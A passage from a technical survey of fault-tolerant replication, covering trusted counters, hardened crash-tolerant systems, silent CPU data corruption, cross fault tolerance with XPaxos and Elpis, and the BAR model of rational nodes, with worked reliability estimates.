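A protocol with 2f+1 replicas cannot tolerate a broken counter. Gupta and colleagues show that a faulty leader whose counter can go backwards can sign contradictory messages without help from another faulty replica. If the network delays messages between the correct replicas, the leader can form one quorum with f of them and another with the remaining f.

Adding replicas does not protect against a broken trusted counter. A group of 21 is meant to tolerate ten Byzantine replicas, but one broken counter can split the other 20, all correct, into two groups of ten that carry out different commands. An ordinary Byzantine protocol with 31 replicas stays safe even if ten of them equivocate. Buying counters from different makers does not solve the problem either, since a flaw in any one of them may be enough to cause a split.

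Powell's figures show how reliable the counter has to be. Three of his machines form three pairs, so with perfect counters they lose about 3(λT)², or 156 missions in a billion. Four replicas without counters lose 313. Now suppose that a share x of machine faults also breaks the machine's counter, and count the system as lost whenever that happens. This adds 3xλT. The two designs break even when

3xλT + 3(λT)² = 6(λT)²

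x = λT ≈ 0.00023

The three replicas are better only if fewer than about one machine fault in 4,400 breaks the counter, a stricter requirement than the one in 1,750 for Powell's crash-only pair. But this requirement covers only a counter and a key, which engineers can isolate and examine separately, while the crash assumption covers everything a faulty machine might do.

Bessani and colleagues say such isolation requires the trusted part to control every resource it depends on, resist tampering both through its own interface and from outside, and be validated. SGX fails the first two requirements when it keeps the counter on the host's disk. Hammar and Stadler describe three ways to build the barrier: a separate secure processor, a small security kernel, or a virtualization layer that keeps the replica apart from the protected functions. They chose virtualization, partly because it lets the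 protected side replace a compromised replica with a fresh copy. The barrier is then software, and its coverage is the probability that this software has no exploitable flaw.

### Hardening against accidental corruption

Trusted parts guard against an attacker who controls the rest of the machine, but many wrong messages are accidental. In July 2008, Amazon's S3 storage service was down for eight hours after a handful of messages, each with a single corrupted bit, spread false information about the system's state between servers. The messages were still intelligible, and Amazon had no checksum on that particular information.

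*Practical Hardening of Crash-Tolerant Systems* (Correia, Gómez Ferro and colleagues, 2012) cites this outage among 21 failure events and studies. Some of the failures came from misconfigured systems or bugs in client programs, which even a Byzantine protocol would not have tolerated. The failures that replicas running the same software could have tolerated came mostly from corrupted data, and Correia and colleagues found no sign of adversarial behaviour in them.

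Their Arbitrary State Corruption model therefore lets a fault change any number of a program's variables to any values, and make the program jump to any of its instructions. Two premises limit this:

- Immediately after a fault changes a variable, the variable differs from its backup copy.
- At most one fault occurs while the program handles a single message, which takes a few milliseconds at most.

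A hardened replica keeps two copies of its state, S and R, on the same machine. It handles each incoming message as follows:

1. It checks the message's checksum.
2. It runs the relevant part of the program on S and puts the changes in a temporary buffer.
3. It runs the same part again on R. In both runs, it compares each variable with its copy before using it, and crashes if they differ.
4. It applies the buffered changes to S and checks that both runs changed the same variables.
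5. It writes the outgoing message from S and computes the message's checksum from R.

Suppose the first run wrongly computes "open" and the second correctly computes "shut". The message then contains "open" with the checksum for "shut", and the receiver discards it. The fault looks like a lost message to the other replicas. The program also sets markers, each with its own copy, to detect steps that a fault made it skip or repeat.

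This scheme has no trusted part, since a fault may hit the backup copy, the markers or the checks. Correia and colleagues prove that no correct replica acts on a corrupted message if the two premises hold.

Paxos, a standard protocol for crash faults, still needs only 2f+1 replicas when hardened with a library that applies the method to existing programs. The hardened version's maximum throughput was 10% to 70% higher than that of PBFT. A partially hardened version of the ZooKeeper coordination service lost about 17% of its throughput. The service's data was outside the hardened part, so clients have to wait for f+1 matching replies instead of accepting the first.

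### What the fault injection tested

Correia and colleagues flipped bits in the leader of a Paxos group, because the leader is the replica most likely to spread an error. They ran the same number of trials with and without hardening:

| What they corrupted | Trials of each version | Errors spread undetected, unprotected | Errors spread undetected, hardened | Errors caught by hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
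| Program code before loading | 1,818 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Program code while running | 1,047 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Pointers (references to other data) | 4,000 | 66 | 0 | 164 |
| Simple values | 1,237 | 27 | 0 | 166 |
| Total | 8,102 | 96 | 0 | 331 |

An undetected error spread in about 1.2% of the unprotected trials and in none of the 8,102 hardened ones. An engineer can therefore be 95% confident that, with hardening, fewer than one such fault in 2,700 spreads an undetected error.

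This is good evidence that the checks work, but it is not much of a test of the premises behind them. In the trials with pointers and values, which account for 93 of the 96 errors that spread, Correia and colleagues changed one field once. A fault like that cannot corrupt both copies in the same way. Corrupted code is a better test, because both runs may execute the same bad instruction. But an error spread in only three of the 2,865 unprotected trials with corrupted code, so the hardening had almost nothing to stop.

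Correia and colleagues justified the premises by observing that the failures in their survey seemed to be transient. They also cited experiments in which permanent hardware faults usually caused a quick crash.

### Processors that repeat their mistakes

Evidence from large fleets has since weakened that justification. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google reported a few defective processor cores per several thousand machines. These cores kept running but sometimes computed wrong results without warning. One made consistent errors when encrypting data. Decrypting the data on the same core returned the original, so a check run there would have passed, but decrypting it on any other core produced gibberish.

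Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues at Meta described a similar case in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021). One core computed the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156, although it got the 52nd power right. A program that used such calculations to work out file sizes therefore treated some files as empty and left them out when it unpacked the data.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a larger survey of more than a million processors at Alibaba and found that about 3.6 in 10,000 produced silent errors, more than three times the Google rate that Frank and colleagues cite. If this rate is comparable with Frank and colleagues' figure of 4% a year for ordinary server faults, about one fault in 110 is a silent wrong computation. UpRight's six replicas would still do better than seven, since the break-even point is one in 66.

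Errors that repeat in this way break both of Correia and colleagues' premises. If a core miscomputes the water level whenever it meets a certain input, it computes the same wrong value in both runs. S and R then both hold that value, the checksum matches, and the receiver accepts the message. The defect has caused two errors while the replica handled one message, and it has left no difference between the copies.

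Some defective cores are less consistent. The Google engineers found that error rates differed by many orders of magnitude from core to core. Hardening will catch a defect that affects only one of the two runs, but these fleet figures don't show what share of silent errors would repeat in both. That share determines the coverage of the premises.

Running the second copy on a different core would catch many repeated errors, unless both cores had the same defect. A stronger check compares separate machines. In *Decentralized Validation for Non-malicious Arbitrary Fault Tolerance in Paxos* (Barbieri, dos Santos and Vieira, 2020), each replica attaches a checksum of its state to its votes and shuts itself down if its checksum differs from the majority's. Because replicas run at different speeds, they update the checksum only at intervals, such as every hundred state changes, so a corrupted replica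 may give wrong answers in the meantime. The method also fails if a majority goes wrong in the same interval, which a shared bug could cause.

### The same defences against an attacker

Barbieri and colleagues use a fault model in which only replicas can create valid messages and a faulty replica never creates one. Checksums make the second condition likely to hold if faults are accidental, because random damage rarely produces a matching checksum. Accidental faults follow some probability distribution, even if it is unknown. Barbieri and colleagues note that malicious faults, which follow none, can occur in response to the defences.

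An attacker who takes over a hardened replica can write "shut" into both S and R and send it with a correct checksum. The checks will find nothing wrong, because the attacker controls the machine that runs them. The attacker can also send "open" to B and "shut" to C, each with a valid checksum. Correia and colleagues state that they treat security as a separate problem.

If the same attacker takes over a machine with a trinket, they can manipulate nearly everything on it in the same way, but they still cannot get signatures on two different commands as message 7. That limit applies whatever the attacker wants or knows about the defence, as long as the trinket itself is not compromised. The trinket does not help against the defective core at Meta, because if a replica miscalculates the water level and sends the same wrong command to everyone, the trinket will sign it. A system exposed to both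 dangers needs the trinket's counter and a comparison of results between machines. With 2f+1 replicas, clients make that comparison when they wait for f+1 matching replies.

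## Cross fault tolerance: faulty machines without control of the network

A trusted counter lets 2f+1 replicas tolerate f Byzantine faults because it stops a faulty machine from equivocating. Cross fault tolerance, or XFT, needs the same number of replicas but no special hardware. A faulty machine can still equivocate, but the designer assumes it will rarely do so while the network is also cutting off correct machines. *XFT* (Liu, Viotti and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model and a protocol for it, XPaxos.

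### Who controls the network

A Byzantine protocol for a partially synchronous network must withstand an adversary who controls both the faulty machines and when each message arrives. Suppose three replicas control the sluice gate, a decision takes two votes, and A is faulty. A joins B in voting for "open" and C in voting for "shut", so both decisions get two votes. The attack works only if something delays the messages between B and C long enough that they act before comparing A's signed votes. PBFT uses a fourth replica to protect against a faulty replica combined with such delays.

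Liu and colleagues argue that in many deployments nobody controls both the faulty machines and the network. A memory error in machine A doesn't usually slow the link between B and C, and an intruder who breaks into a machine in California has no obvious way to delay traffic between Virginia and Tokyo. They say operators had not adopted Byzantine protocols because of the overhead of guarding against an adversary who controls both.

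XFT has three main proposed uses. It can protect against accidental faults in systems that nobody is attacking. It can also protect replicas spread over a wide area, where messages have several routes and an attacker would find it hard to flood the network. The third use is in a blockchain run by a known set of participants, who may profit from cheating but usually can't disrupt communication among the rest.

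Cross fault tolerance assumes that an attacker who controls faulty machines does not also control the network, but the protocol does not enforce this. The assumption fails if the attacker is the company that runs both the machines and the network. *Recipe* (Giantsidi, Giortamis et al., 2025) includes a misbehaving cloud operator among the threats to replicated services. Placing replicas with different operators would make the assumption safer. However, an attacker may not need to control the network, because overloading a correct replica also makes it respond late.

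### Partitioned replicas and anarchy

The model has a time limit, Δ, for delivering and processing a message between two correct replicas. It measures network faults by the number of partitioned replicas, which are those outside the largest group in which every pair can communicate within Δ. If two groups tie, only one counts as the largest. In the Cloudflare outage, replicas 1 and 3 lost contact with each other but both could reach replica 2. The group of replicas 1 and 2 tied with the group of replicas 2 and 3, so exactly one replica was partitioned.

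A correct machine that is slow to process messages also counts as partitioned. Liu and colleagues justify this by saying that processing time is never a problem compared with network delays. In a later timing study, Porto and colleagues traced most long delays to the machines, which suggests otherwise. Their finding doesn't affect the proof, which treats both kinds of delay alike, but it matters when a designer estimates how often replicas will be late.

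Liu and colleagues write t for the number of faults that the group should tolerate, which is one for three replicas and two for five. They call any Byzantine fault other than a crash a non-crash fault. The system is in anarchy when both of these conditions hold:

- At least one replica has a non-crash fault.
- The crashed replicas, the replicas with non-crash faults and the correct but partitioned replicas together number more than t.

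An XFT protocol guarantees safety in every run where the system is never in anarchy. With 2t+1 replicas, this means the protocol is safe as long as either no replica misbehaves or a majority of replicas are correct and in timely contact.

Liu and colleagues compare this guarantee with those of three older kinds of protocol:

| Protocol | Safe with | Live with |
|---|---|---|
| Crash-tolerant, such as Paxos | any number of crashed or partitioned replicas, but no non-crash faults | fewer than n/2 crashed or partitioned replicas, but no non-crash faults |
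| Asynchronous Byzantine, such as PBFT | fewer than n/3 non-crash faults and any number of crashed or partitioned replicas | fewer than n/3 faults of all kinds together |
| Synchronous Byzantine with signatures | up to n−1 non-crash faults, but no partitioned replicas | up to n−1 faulty machines, but no partitioned replicas |
| XFT, such as XPaxos | any number of crashed or partitioned replicas if there are no non-crash faults; otherwise fewer than n/2 faults of all kinds together | fewer than n/2 faults of all kinds together |

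(Liu and colleagues use "asynchronous" for protocols that assume partial synchrony.)

XFT is at least as good as crash tolerance in every case, but neither XFT nor Byzantine tolerance is better than the other in every case. With five replicas, XPaxos is safe with two non-crash faults if the other three replicas are in contact, while PBFT tolerates only one. If one of the five misbehaves and two others are partitioned, PBFT is safe and XPaxos is not. A synchronous Byzantine protocol survives four misbehaving replicas out of five when the replicas only have to agree on one signed command, but a single partitioned replica may break it.

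The limit covers the combined total, which keeps the number of replicas low. Visigoth, which has separate limits, would need at least 3t+1 replicas to tolerate t slow and t lying ones. XPaxos needs only 2t+1 to tolerate t replicas that are slow or lying, but it cannot tolerate t of each at once.

### How XPaxos commits a command

XPaxos works in periods called views. In each view, t+1 of the replicas are active and form the "synchronous group", led by a primary. The other t are passive and may receive copies of the results later. With three replicas, A and B might be active first, then A and C, then B and C. All replicas know this order in advance.

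Suppose A is the primary, B is the other active replica, and the last command was number 6. A client's command goes through these steps:

1. The client sends A a signed request to open the gate.
2. A gives the request number 7, signs a statement linking the two, records it in a "prepare log" and sends both to B.
3. B checks the signatures and the number, executes the command and signs a statement that includes a hash of the result. It stores both signed statements in its "commit log" and sends its own to A.
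4. A executes the command and checks its result against B's hash. It adds the statements to its own commit log and sends the client the result together with B's statement.
5. The client accepts the result if A's and B's versions match.

The client therefore can't accept a wrong result from just one active replica. But every active replica has to take part, so one that crashes, sends false messages or responds too slowly can stop the group. The replicas then move to the next view.

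With larger groups, the primary sends the numbered request to the other active replicas, which send signed confirmations to the whole group. The client waits for t+1 matching results.

### Changing the view

The view change is the step that depends on the network. The old and new groups may share only one replica, which may be faulty, so XPaxos gives the other members of the old group time to report.

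Suppose A and B have committed "open" as command 7, and the next group is A and C. A is faulty and wants C to accept "shut" as command 7. The change proceeds as follows:

1. An active replica that suspects a problem sends a signed notice to all the others.
2. Every replica stops work in the old view and sends its commit log to the new active replicas.
3. Each new active replica waits for at least n−t logs, and in any case for 2Δ. This allows one Δ for the notice to reach a replica and another for its log to arrive.
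4. The new active replicas exchange all the logs they have collected. For each number, they keep the committed command from the latest view.
5. The new primary proposes these commands again, and the group commits them before accepting new ones.

A can give C a log that ends at command 6. But if B is in contact with C, B's log arrives within 2Δ and contains "open" with A's signature, so C accepts only "open".

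If B's log is late, C has only its own log and A's. That meets the minimum of two, so C may accept "shut" as command 7 even though B has already opened its gate. The system is then in anarchy, because A is misbehaving and either B or C is partitioned.

The same argument works for larger groups. Outside anarchy, at most t replicas are faulty or partitioned when any replica misbehaves. The old and new groups each have t+1 members, so each has at least one member that is correct and in contact. The correct member of the old group can pass everything that group committed to the correct member of the new one. Every new active replica collects logs for itself, because a faulty primary could otherwise omit some of them.

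### Finding faults before they matter

A non-crash fault that is harmless at first can become dangerous if it lasts until the network fails. If A's disk loses command 7, B can still supply it, but only while B is reachable. Liu and colleagues therefore added an optional fault detector that checks for such losses at each view change.

The replicas exchange their prepare logs as well as their commit logs. B's commit log contains A's signed statement about command 7, and A must have recorded that statement before sending it. If command 7 is missing from A's prepare log, the mismatch proves that A is faulty. A's commit log can expose a loss by B in the same way.

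The detector finds any fault that would cause inconsistency in anarchy, as long as the fault occurs outside anarchy. A fault can escape detection only if it first appears when enough other replicas are already crashed or partitioned. A failing disk would do this only by chance, but an attacker can arrange it. An intruder who controls A can follow the protocol until B is cut off and then withhold the log.

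### Tests on Amazon's cloud

To choose Δ, Liu and colleagues measured delays between six Amazon data centres in North and South America, Europe, Asia and Australia. For three months, a machine in each centre sent a test message to every other centre ten times a second. Average round-trip times ranged from 88 to 394 milliseconds. Between any two centres, 99.99% of round trips took less than 2.5 seconds, so they set Δ to half of that, 1.25 seconds.

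Some network faults lasted up to three minutes. Covering 99.999% of round trips between Virginia and California would have required a limit of 82 seconds. A cautious limit is less of a problem for XPaxos than for most synchronous protocols, because XPaxos waits for 2Δ only when it changes the view.

Liu and colleagues then compared XPaxos with PBFT, with a faster Byzantine protocol called Zyzzyva, and with a version of Paxos tuned for long distances. They set up each protocol to tolerate one fault, with the primary in California, a second replica in Virginia and a third in Tokyo. PBFT and Zyzzyva also had a fourth replica in Europe. Clients in California sent requests of one or four kilobytes to a service that did no work, so that only the protocols affected the speed.

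XPaxos performed almost as well as Paxos and much better than the Byzantine protocols. Network capacity was the bottleneck, and XPaxos's primary sends each request to only one other replica, while Zyzzyva's sends it to three. The ranking was the same in groups that tolerate two faults. XPaxos also handled more requests than the crash-tolerant protocol built into the coordination service ZooKeeper, whose leader sends each request to all the other replicas.

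In a separate test with 2,500 clients, Liu and colleagues crashed each of three XPaxos replicas in turn and restarted it 20 seconds later. Each view change took less than ten seconds.

These results show that XPaxos adds little overhead compared with crash tolerance when there are no faults, and that it recovers from crashes. None of the tests included a replica that sent false messages or lost part of its log, so the evidence that XPaxos tolerates such faults comes from the proof.

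### Counting nines of consistency

Liu and colleagues also estimated how often each kind of protocol would be safe. They express the result in nines, so that a probability of 0.999 is three nines, rounded down. In their first example, each machine has these probabilities at any given moment:

- 0.0009 that it has crashed
- 0.0001 that it has a non-crash fault
- 0.001 that it is partitioned

One machine fault in ten is then something other than a crash. All faults are independent.

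Three crash-tolerant replicas lose their guarantee as soon as one of them has a non-crash fault. The probability of such a fault is about 3 × 0.0001, or 300 in a million, so the guarantee holds with a probability of about 0.9997, or three nines.

Three XPaxos replicas lose it only if one has a non-crash fault and another is faulty or partitioned. Each of the other two is faulty with probability 0.001 and partitioned with probability 0.001, so the total is about

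3 × 0.0001 × (2 × 0.001 + 2 × 0.001) = 0.0000012

This is 1.2 in a million, or five nines. Four PBFT replicas lose safety only if two of them have non-crash faults. The probability of that is about 6 × 0.0001², or 0.06 in a million, which gives seven nines.

The same probabilities can be applied to liveness:

| Protocol | Replicas | Safety not guaranteed, per million | Nines of consistency | Liveness not guaranteed, per million |
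|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-tolerant | 3 | 300 | 3 | 311 |
| XPaxos | 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 12 |
| PBFT | 4 | 0.06 | 7 | 24 |

In this example, XPaxos removes more than 99% of the crash-tolerant system's exposure without an extra machine. PBFT is about 20 times safer still, but it is unavailable twice as often because it needs three of its four replicas working, while XPaxos needs two of three.

Rounding to nines can exaggerate small differences. In a second example, Liu and colleagues make the network ten times as reliable, and XPaxos gains a sixth nine, but the underlying risk falls by only about half, from 1.2 to 0.6 in a million, because ordinary machine faults now account for most of what remains.

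Liu and colleagues also say that XFT can be more consistent than a Byzantine protocol. For groups that tolerate one fault, their condition is that the probability that a machine is correct and in contact must exceed the 1.5th power of the probability that it has no non-crash fault. When faults are rare, crashes and partitions together must therefore be less than half as common as non-crash faults. In their first example, crashes and partitions are 19 times as common as non-crash faults. Even where the condition holds, XPaxos is only slightly more consistent.

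### When the faults arrive together

The safety proof requires only the absence of anarchy, not that faults are independent. The calculation of nines does require independence, because it multiplies the probability of a non-crash fault by the probability of a second fault. *XFT* (Liu, Viotti and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, includes independence in its description of the model. Independence is plausible for a memory error and a damaged cable on different continents, but less so for the effects of a faulty configuration update, which could corrupt one replica and cut off another.

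Liu and colleagues don't calculate the effect of related faults, but it is easy to add to their first example. Let c be the share of non-crash faults that arrive together with a second fault, whether that is a crash, a partition or another non-crash fault. The probability that XPaxos loses its safety guarantee is then about

3 × 0.0001 × (c + (1−c) × 0.004)

The 0.004 is the chance of a second fault by coincidence. The results are:

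| Non-crash faults that arrive with a second fault | Safety not guaranteed, per million | Nines of consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 31 | 4 |
| All | 300 | 3 |

If one non-crash fault in ten is accompanied by a second, related fault, the risk rises from about one in a million to about 30 in a million. If all of them are, XPaxos is no safer than a crash-tolerant protocol. Related faults outnumber coincidental ones once more than about one non-crash fault in 250 is accompanied by a related fault.

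XPaxos keeps its five nines only if c is below about one in 34. To be 95% confident of that, an engineer would have to examine about 100 non-crash faults and find that none came with a second fault. If about 0.01% of servers develop a non-crash fault each year, in line with the Google figure Frank and colleagues cite, an operator of 100,000 servers would need ten years to observe that many. The coverage of XFT's main assumption is therefore hard to measure, but even if c is one in ten, XPaxos is about ten times safer than a crash-tolerant protocol.

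PBFT would do better than XPaxos if the second fault is a crash or a delay, because four PBFT replicas remain safe. If it is another non-crash fault, perhaps from a bug that both machines share, PBFT loses safety about as often as XPaxos does.

The figures give the chance of anarchy at a single moment, so they understate the risk from an attacker who can wait. Suppose an intruder holds one replica and the link between the other two is late 0.01% of the time, close to the worst that Liu and colleagues measured. If each lapse lasts three minutes, one will occur about every three weeks. The intruder does not need to control the network, only to notice the lapse and trigger a view change.

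### Later protocols and a limit on all of them

In *Generalized Consensus for Practical Fault Tolerance*, Garg, Peluso and colleagues (2019) accepted the XFT model but criticised XPaxos. All commands go through one primary, which slows distant clients and halts the service when the primary fails. The number of possible groups of active replicas also grows steeply, from three groups for three replicas to 35 for seven and more than 350,000 for 21. XPaxos may have to try many of them to find one without a faulty member. Liu and colleagues had suggested rotating only the primary in large systems and choosing the other active replicas pseudorandomly, but they left out the details.

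Garg and colleagues' protocol, Elpis, has no single leader. Each replica owns some of the objects that commands act on and puts the commands for those objects in order. If a dam has a north gate and a south gate, one replica can order the commands for the north gate while another handles the south. The replicas don't have to agree on which gate moved first. If a client's replica fails, the client tries another, and it has to try at most t+1 replicas.

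In tests on Amazon's cloud, Elpis ran up to twice as fast as XPaxos and up to 3.5 times as fast as the Byzantine protocols. Garg and colleagues also made one replica, and later a second, alter the requests it passed on. The other replicas detected this, and the service continued at a lower speed. This tests XFT more directly than crashing replicas does, but the system was never in anarchy during the test.

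No redesign can remove the underlying weakness without more replicas. Blum, Katz and Loss (2019), in *Synchronous Consensus with Optimal Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees*, set out to extend XFT to malicious faults in a network with no time limits. They proved that a protocol can tolerate s malicious replicas when the network is synchronous, and also a of them when it is asynchronous, only if

n > 2s + a

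With 2t+1 replicas and s = t, this leaves a = 0. Any protocol that tolerates the maximum number of faults on a good network with 2t+1 replicas therefore cannot tolerate even one malicious replica on a bad network. Six replicas allow two malicious faults on a good network and one on a bad one. UpRight also needs six replicas to tolerate two faults, one of which may involve sending false messages, so the sixth replica provides similar protection in both models.

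Other researchers have weakened the synchronous model from the opposite direction. *Synchronous, with a Chance of Partition Tolerance* (Guo, Pass and Shi, 2019) allows some honest participants to be offline at any given time while dishonest ones collude. Blum and colleagues point out that protocols of this kind fail completely if every link may be slow. XPaxos would still be safe in that case, provided no replica misbehaved. *Hamster* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a faster synchronous Byzantine protocol that can be adapted to replicas that become slow at different times. *Granular Synchrony* (Giridharan, Abraham and colleagues, 2024) models each link separately, so that a network can contain both reliable links and links with no limit on delay.

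Milošević, Cason and colleagues (2024), in *How Robust Are Synchronous Consensus Protocols?*, make almost the same assumption about attackers as Liu and colleagues. Their adversary coordinates the faulty machines but can't delay the honest ones. They studied what a malicious leader can achieve when some messages happen to be late, and found that a late message is often harmless because the same information arrives by another route. Their protocol could sometimes use a time limit less than a tenth as long as the usual cautious choice. This suggests that counting partitioned replicas can overstate the danger in larger groups. The finding offers little reassurance with three replicas, because if the link between B and C is slow, the only other route runs through A.

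### Adoption

Adrian Colyer, who reviewed computer science papers on his blog, wrote in a 2016 post titled *XFT* that the XFT model seemed very well matched to the way companies deploy their systems. But no production system is publicly known to run XPaxos or Elpis. Three years after XPaxos was published, Garg and colleagues still called it the only XFT protocol. In 2025, Giantsidi and colleagues still described storage systems, coordination services and ledgers as relying on crash-tolerant protocols.

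*CFT-Forensics* (2023) adds accountability to those protocols without changing how many faults they survive. A replica that breaks the protocol can be held responsible afterwards.

Liu and colleagues expected that a protocol that needed no more machines than crash tolerance, and ran about as fast, would remove the main obstacle to wider protection. XPaxos has no known users, which suggests that machines and speed were not the only obstacles. An operator who switches to it also has to choose a time limit, maintain a more complicated view change and trust that machine faults and network faults will not coincide.

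## Rational and selfish nodes: limiting the motive

Cross fault tolerance assumes that machine faults and network failures rarely coincide. Other models make assumptions about why a machine would misbehave. They suit services whose machines belong to many owners, each of whom may gain by cheating. The protocol makes cheating unprofitable, which works only if the designer has correctly judged what the owners want.

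### When every participant gains by cheating

Suppose 100 people agree to store backup copies of each other's files. They all want their own files kept safe, but each could save disk space by deleting everyone else's. Under partial synchrony, a Byzantine protocol for 100 machines tolerates up to 33 faulty ones. All 100 owners have the same reason to cheat, so the designer can't justify assuming that at most 33 will.

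Real users do behave selfishly. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) cites a study of Gnutella, an early file-sharing network, in which almost 70% of users shared no files and the top 1% of sharing hosts provided nearly half of the responses. Cheating also takes little skill. *BAR Primer* (Clement, Li and colleagues, 2008) notes that an owner only has to download and install a modified program.

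A broken machine may do things that benefit nobody, so assuming that every node is selfish doesn't account for all failures. *Leveraging Altruism in Cooperative Services* (Martin, 2007) gives the example of a misconfigured router that announced itself as the best path to most of the internet and disrupted connections around the world for more than two hours.

### The BAR model

Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, therefore combined both kinds of misbehaviour in one model. BAR stands for its three classes of participant, which it calls nodes:

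- Byzantine nodes may do anything, for any reason.
- Altruistic nodes follow the protocol exactly, even if they would gain by departing from it.
- Rational nodes depart from the protocol if and only if doing so raises their net utility. Their utility function, which the designer knows, counts benefits such as backup space and costs such as storage, bandwidth, electricity and possible fines.

The model limits only the number of Byzantine nodes. The protocol by Aiyer and colleagues needs 3f+2 nodes to tolerate f Byzantine nodes, so a group of 100 can include 32 Byzantine nodes, and the other 68 can all be rational.

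A designer can aim for an incentive-compatible protocol or a BAR-tolerant one. An incentive-compatible protocol is safe and live, and every rational node does best by following it exactly. A BAR-tolerant protocol is safe and live whatever rational nodes do for their own benefit, so they may take harmless shortcuts. Every incentive-compatible protocol is also BAR-tolerant.

### The premises about rational nodes

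Before anyone can prove that a rational node will follow a protocol, the model has to specify how such a node makes decisions. Aiyer and colleagues assume the following:

- The designer knows the utility function. Nodes care about how much work they do, for example, but not about whose request they are serving.
- Taking part is worth more than it costs in the long run. If it isn't, rational nodes stop participating and the service loses liveness, though not safety.
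- Rational nodes are pessimistic. Each one assumes that all f Byzantine nodes are present and will do it as much harm as they can, and it accepts no increase in the risk of losing the service.
- If no node can gain by being the only one to deviate, all rational nodes follow the protocol. Game theorists call this situation a Nash equilibrium.
- Ties go to the protocol. A node that would gain nothing by deviating doesn't deviate, and a node that would gain nothing by delaying a message sends it promptly.
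- Rational nodes don't collude.

They also assume that a trusted authority controls who joins. Otherwise one owner could create many nodes, or return under a new name after being expelled.

Aiyer and colleagues classify a node as Byzantine if it colludes with others or if its utility function is unknown, as when its owner enjoys harming the service. This keeps the proof correct, but the limit f must then cover everyone whose motives the designer has misjudged. If 33 of the 68 rational nodes in the group of 100 collude, the group has at least 33 Byzantine nodes and the protocol guarantees nothing.

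### How a protocol discourages cheating

Misbehaviour is easiest to punish when it leaves written evidence. Aiyer and colleagues built a cooperative backup service, BAR-B, in which a node that agrees to store a piece of a file signs a receipt containing the piece's hash. If the owner later asks for the piece and the node sends back different data, also signed, the two signed messages prove misbehaviour. Any node can check this proof, and the group expels the culprit. A node can avoid punishment by returning the right data, or by showing that its 30-day obligation has expired or that the owner has since replaced the piece.

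Silence is harder to punish, because a third party can't tell whether B ignored A's request or A never sent one. BAR-B can route the request through a "witness", a role the whole group performs as a replicated service. If B doesn't answer the witness in time, the group has its own record of the failure. Sending every file through the group would be slow, so A normally sends the request straight to B and registers only a short summary of it with the witness. If B ignores the request, A has to repeat it in full through the witness. Answering through the witness takes B more work, so B has a reason to answer A directly.

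The witness depends on the group's own protocol, which has to give nodes a reason to send its messages. Three mechanisms do this:

- Nodes withhold service. If A is expecting a message from B, it ignores B's other messages and sends B nothing more until the expected one arrives.
- The protocol balances costs. After a timeout, a node has to forward either the command it received or a notice that no command arrived. A short notice would be cheaper to send, which would tempt nodes to pretend that they had received nothing. The notice is therefore as long as the longest possible command.
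- Late nodes do penance. A node whose timeout messages come too early or too late has to send extra messages that serve no other purpose, and these cost it more than it could gain by delaying. The node that reports the lateness doesn't have to receive them, so reporting costs it nothing extra.

Nodes also take turns proposing commands, since a rational node would have no reason to propose someone else's. A slow proposer wants the group to adopt its command eventually, while the others want to finish and move on to their own turns. Because of this conflict, the protocol keeps the proposer out of the steps that conclude its turn, and it needs 3f+2 nodes instead of 3f+1 to make up for the missing participant.

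Aiyer and colleagues prove that the protocol is incentive-compatible by showing, for each message, that a node gains nothing by omitting it, changing it, or sending it early or late. They also show that a node gains nothing by sending additional messages.

### When skipping a message pays

Suppose a step costs a node s, the probability of being caught skipping it is q, and the node loses L if caught. Skipping the step pays if

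s > qL

In a BAR group of five nodes (A, B, C, D and F) that tolerates one Byzantine node, A needs replies from three of the other four when its turn to propose comes. If A saves effort by not sending B a message, B stops dealing with A, but C, D and F can still reply. A gets too few replies only if one of those three is Byzantine and also refuses.

If skipping the message saves A one unit and membership is worth 10,000, A gains by skipping it when the chance of a second refusal is below one in 10,000. At one in 1,000, the expected loss is ten units, so A sends the message. But an owner who plans to leave soon may value the remaining membership at only 500. The expected loss is then half a unit, so A gains by skipping the message.

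The pessimism premise removes this calculation. A pessimistic node assumes that the second refusal is certain, so it sets q to 1 and sends the message whenever membership is worth more than one unit. The proof covers owners who plan for the worst, but an owner who estimates the actual risk and finds it small may behave differently.

### The backup prototype

Aiyer and colleagues designed BAR-B for groups such as 30 co-workers or 500 students in a dormitory. In their tests, the underlying replicated service handled about 15 requests per second. Agreeing on one proposal took less than 60 milliseconds with five nodes and about 175 milliseconds with 23 nodes. PBFT took 15 milliseconds even on slower machines, mainly because it can use faster checks instead of digital signatures. A BAR protocol needs signatures so that nodes can prove misbehaviour to others.

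In an 11-node system, one node could back up 100 megabytes in 219 seconds and retrieve them in 90. Recovery after losing a disk took just under six minutes. The data survived the failure of any three of the ten nodes that stored it. For a two-megabyte file, sending requests directly instead of through the witness cut the time by 40% and the traffic by a factor of five.

These speeds are adequate for backups. Aiyer and colleagues also tested deliberately slow proposers and found that taking turns limits the delay they can cause. But the tests measured performance, not whether real users would try to cheat. The evidence that they wouldn't is the proof, which depends on assumptions about what users want.

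### How laziness breaks a Byzantine protocol

When Aiyer and colleagues introduced BAR, nobody had documented a case in which selfish behaviour broke a Byzantine protocol. Clement and colleagues supplied one in *BAR Primer*, using a broadcast protocol by Dolev and Strong for synchronous networks with signatures. It works as follows:

1. The leader signs a command and sends it to all the other nodes.
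2. A node that receives a new command adds its own signature and relays the command to every node that hasn't yet signed it. It relays at most two different commands.
3. After f+1 rounds, each node accepts the command if it has received exactly one. Otherwise it concludes that the leader is faulty.

A "lazy" node can save messages in the second step by relaying the command to just enough nodes that f+1 others have it, counting those that have already signed. At most f nodes are Byzantine, so at least one of these others will finish the relaying. In a group of 100 that tolerates two faults, a lazy node relays a correct leader's command to two others instead of 98.

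The protocol keeps all its guarantees if only one node is lazy, but every rational node benefits from taking the same shortcut. Suppose five replicas control the sluice gate. A, B and C are rational, and D and F are Byzantine. A is the leader and sends "open" to only three others, B, D and F. B relays it to only D and F, which stay silent. C receives nothing and treats A as faulty, while A and B open their gates.

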